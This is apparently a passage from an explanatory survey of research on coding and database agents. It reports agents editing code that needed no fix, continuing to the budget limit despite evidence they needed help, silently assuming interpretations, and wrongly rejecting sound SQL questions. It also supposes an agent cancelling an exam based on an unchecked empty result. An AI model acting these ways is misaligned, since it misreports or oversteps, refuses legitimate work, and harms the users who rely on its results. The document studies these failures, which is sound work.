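Telling agents to reproduce the bug did not help by itself. Sonnet received this instruction in two versions, one of which also gave it permission to stop. It recognized that the bug was gone about equally often under both (80% and 81%), but left the code alone much more often when it had permission to stop. Gloaguen and colleagues blame training that rewards models for producing changes.

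Given only the report, both agents left code alone more often when it had been badly fixed than when it worked. The badly fixed bugs were harder than average, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it suggests that the agents could not reliably tell a good fix from a bad one. Permission to stop made them stop more often in both situations, but it did not reduce their ability to fix bugs that nobody had tried to fix.

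An agent working on a report that names a missing file or function might do better, because its first search for the name would find nothing. The researchers' test, FixedBench, doesn't show whether it does.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when they can't finish a task without help. They added obstacles to otherwise solvable repair tasks and recorded 19,371 attempts by eight models. In nearly every attempt that needed outside help, the agent found enough evidence to know this, but 34.0% of those attempts still continued until the budget ran out. Giving agents a tool for requesting help cut that share to 6.7%. Like the permission to report that a bug is gone, the tool gives the agent an acceptable way to stop.

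### Faulty questions to a database

A language model that queries a database translates the user's question into SQL, and often does so even when the question makes no sense for that database. In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) made 1,800 flawed questions from 1,800 sound ones and tested 16 models on both sets. Some flawed questions contradicted themselves or asked for things the database had no place to store, while others were ambiguous or left out something essential.

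The models received each question with a description of the database's structure, under three sets of instructions. The table shows how often they detected a flaw and how often they still wrote a query for a sound question.

| Instructions | Flaws noticed, average | Sound questions queried, average | Flaws noticed, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sound questions queried, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a query | 32% | 99% | 27% | 100% |
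| The question may contain errors | 67% | 90% | 71% | Over 99% |
| The question is flawed | 93% | 52% | 92% | 94% |

The third instruction was false for the sound questions, so a model had to rely on the database's structure rather than the prompt. Most models didn't, and the largest Qwen3.5 model wrote queries for only 0.4% of these questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception. Under the second instruction, it detected 71% of the flaws and wrongly rejected only 1% of the sound questions, whereas the average model wrongly rejected 17%. If 130 of 1,000 questions were flawed, the rate Wang and colleagues estimated for ChatGPT, Gemini would catch about 92 and wrongly reject about nine sound questions. The average model would catch 87 and wrongly reject 151. A warning to look for errors therefore doesn't have to cause over-correction, at least when the model can check the question against a complete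 description of what the database stores.

Detection also depended on the kind of flaw. Under the second instruction, the models detected the flaw in 92% of the questions that contradicted the database's structure, the kind of mistake that Mays's program checked for in 1980, but in only 24% of the ambiguous questions. When they missed a flaw, they usually relied on an assumption of their own. For example, a model asked about "person with id 5" may search the table of actors without stating its assumption that "person" means an actor.

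Some recent papers draw on the older theory of cooperative conversation. Zhao and colleagues cite Kaplan, and Bao and colleagues based their types of fault partly on Grice's maxims. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2025) applies the maxim of Quantity to users, who omit what they expect a cooperative system to infer. None of the three borrows CO-OP's method of testing the parts of a failed query, which would help with a problem that PremiseSQL leaves out.

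### Four possible causes of an empty result

None of the flaws in PremiseSQL depends on which records a database contains. The question about F grades in CIS500 would count as sound because the database stores courses, terms and grades. Suppose an agent turns it into this query, which returns nothing:

```
SELECT student FROM grades
WHERE course = 'CIS500' AND term = 'Spring 1977' AND grade = 'F'
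```

Perhaps nobody failed. The user may also be wrong that the course ran, the records may be incomplete, or the model may have written the wrong query because, for example, the database might store the term as "SP77".

The agent can investigate by looking for a minimal failing subquery. Suppose it finds F grades in other courses and CIS500 grades from other terms. The next three searches distinguish between the possible causes.

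| Search | Nobody failed | The course did not run | Grades are missing | The term code is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All grades for "Spring 1977" | Found | Found | Found | Nothing |
| All CIS500 grades for "Spring 1977" | Found | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| CIS500 in that term's timetable | Listed | Not listed | Listed | Listed under "SP77" |

If the first search finds nothing, the condition on the term alone matches no records. The university probably gave grades that spring, so the agent should list the terms in the database, find the right code and run the query again. But if the list begins in 1980, the query was fine and the records don't go back far enough.

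If the first search succeeds and the second finds nothing, the query fails on the combination of course and term. This happens both when the course didn't run and when nobody has entered the grades. Testing more parts of the query can't distinguish these cases, so the agent needs another source that it has reason to think is complete, such as the timetable. It can then reply either that CIS500 didn't run that term or that the course ran but the database has no grades for it.

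If the second search finds grades but no Fs, "none" is probably correct. The agent should still compare the number of grades with the number of students enrolled, in case some grades are missing.

An agent can detect some faulty queries by removing every condition. If the query still returns nothing, that suggests an error in the query, such as joining two tables on the wrong columns. But if a faulty query returns the wrong students instead of none, the agent gets no empty result to prompt a check. CO-OP had the same limitation.

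These extra searches matter more when an action depends on the result. Suppose the department head tells the agent to cancel the CIS500 resit exam if nobody failed. An agent that treats the empty result as proof that nobody failed will cancel the exam in all four cases. If the grades are missing or the term code is wrong, some students may need to take it.
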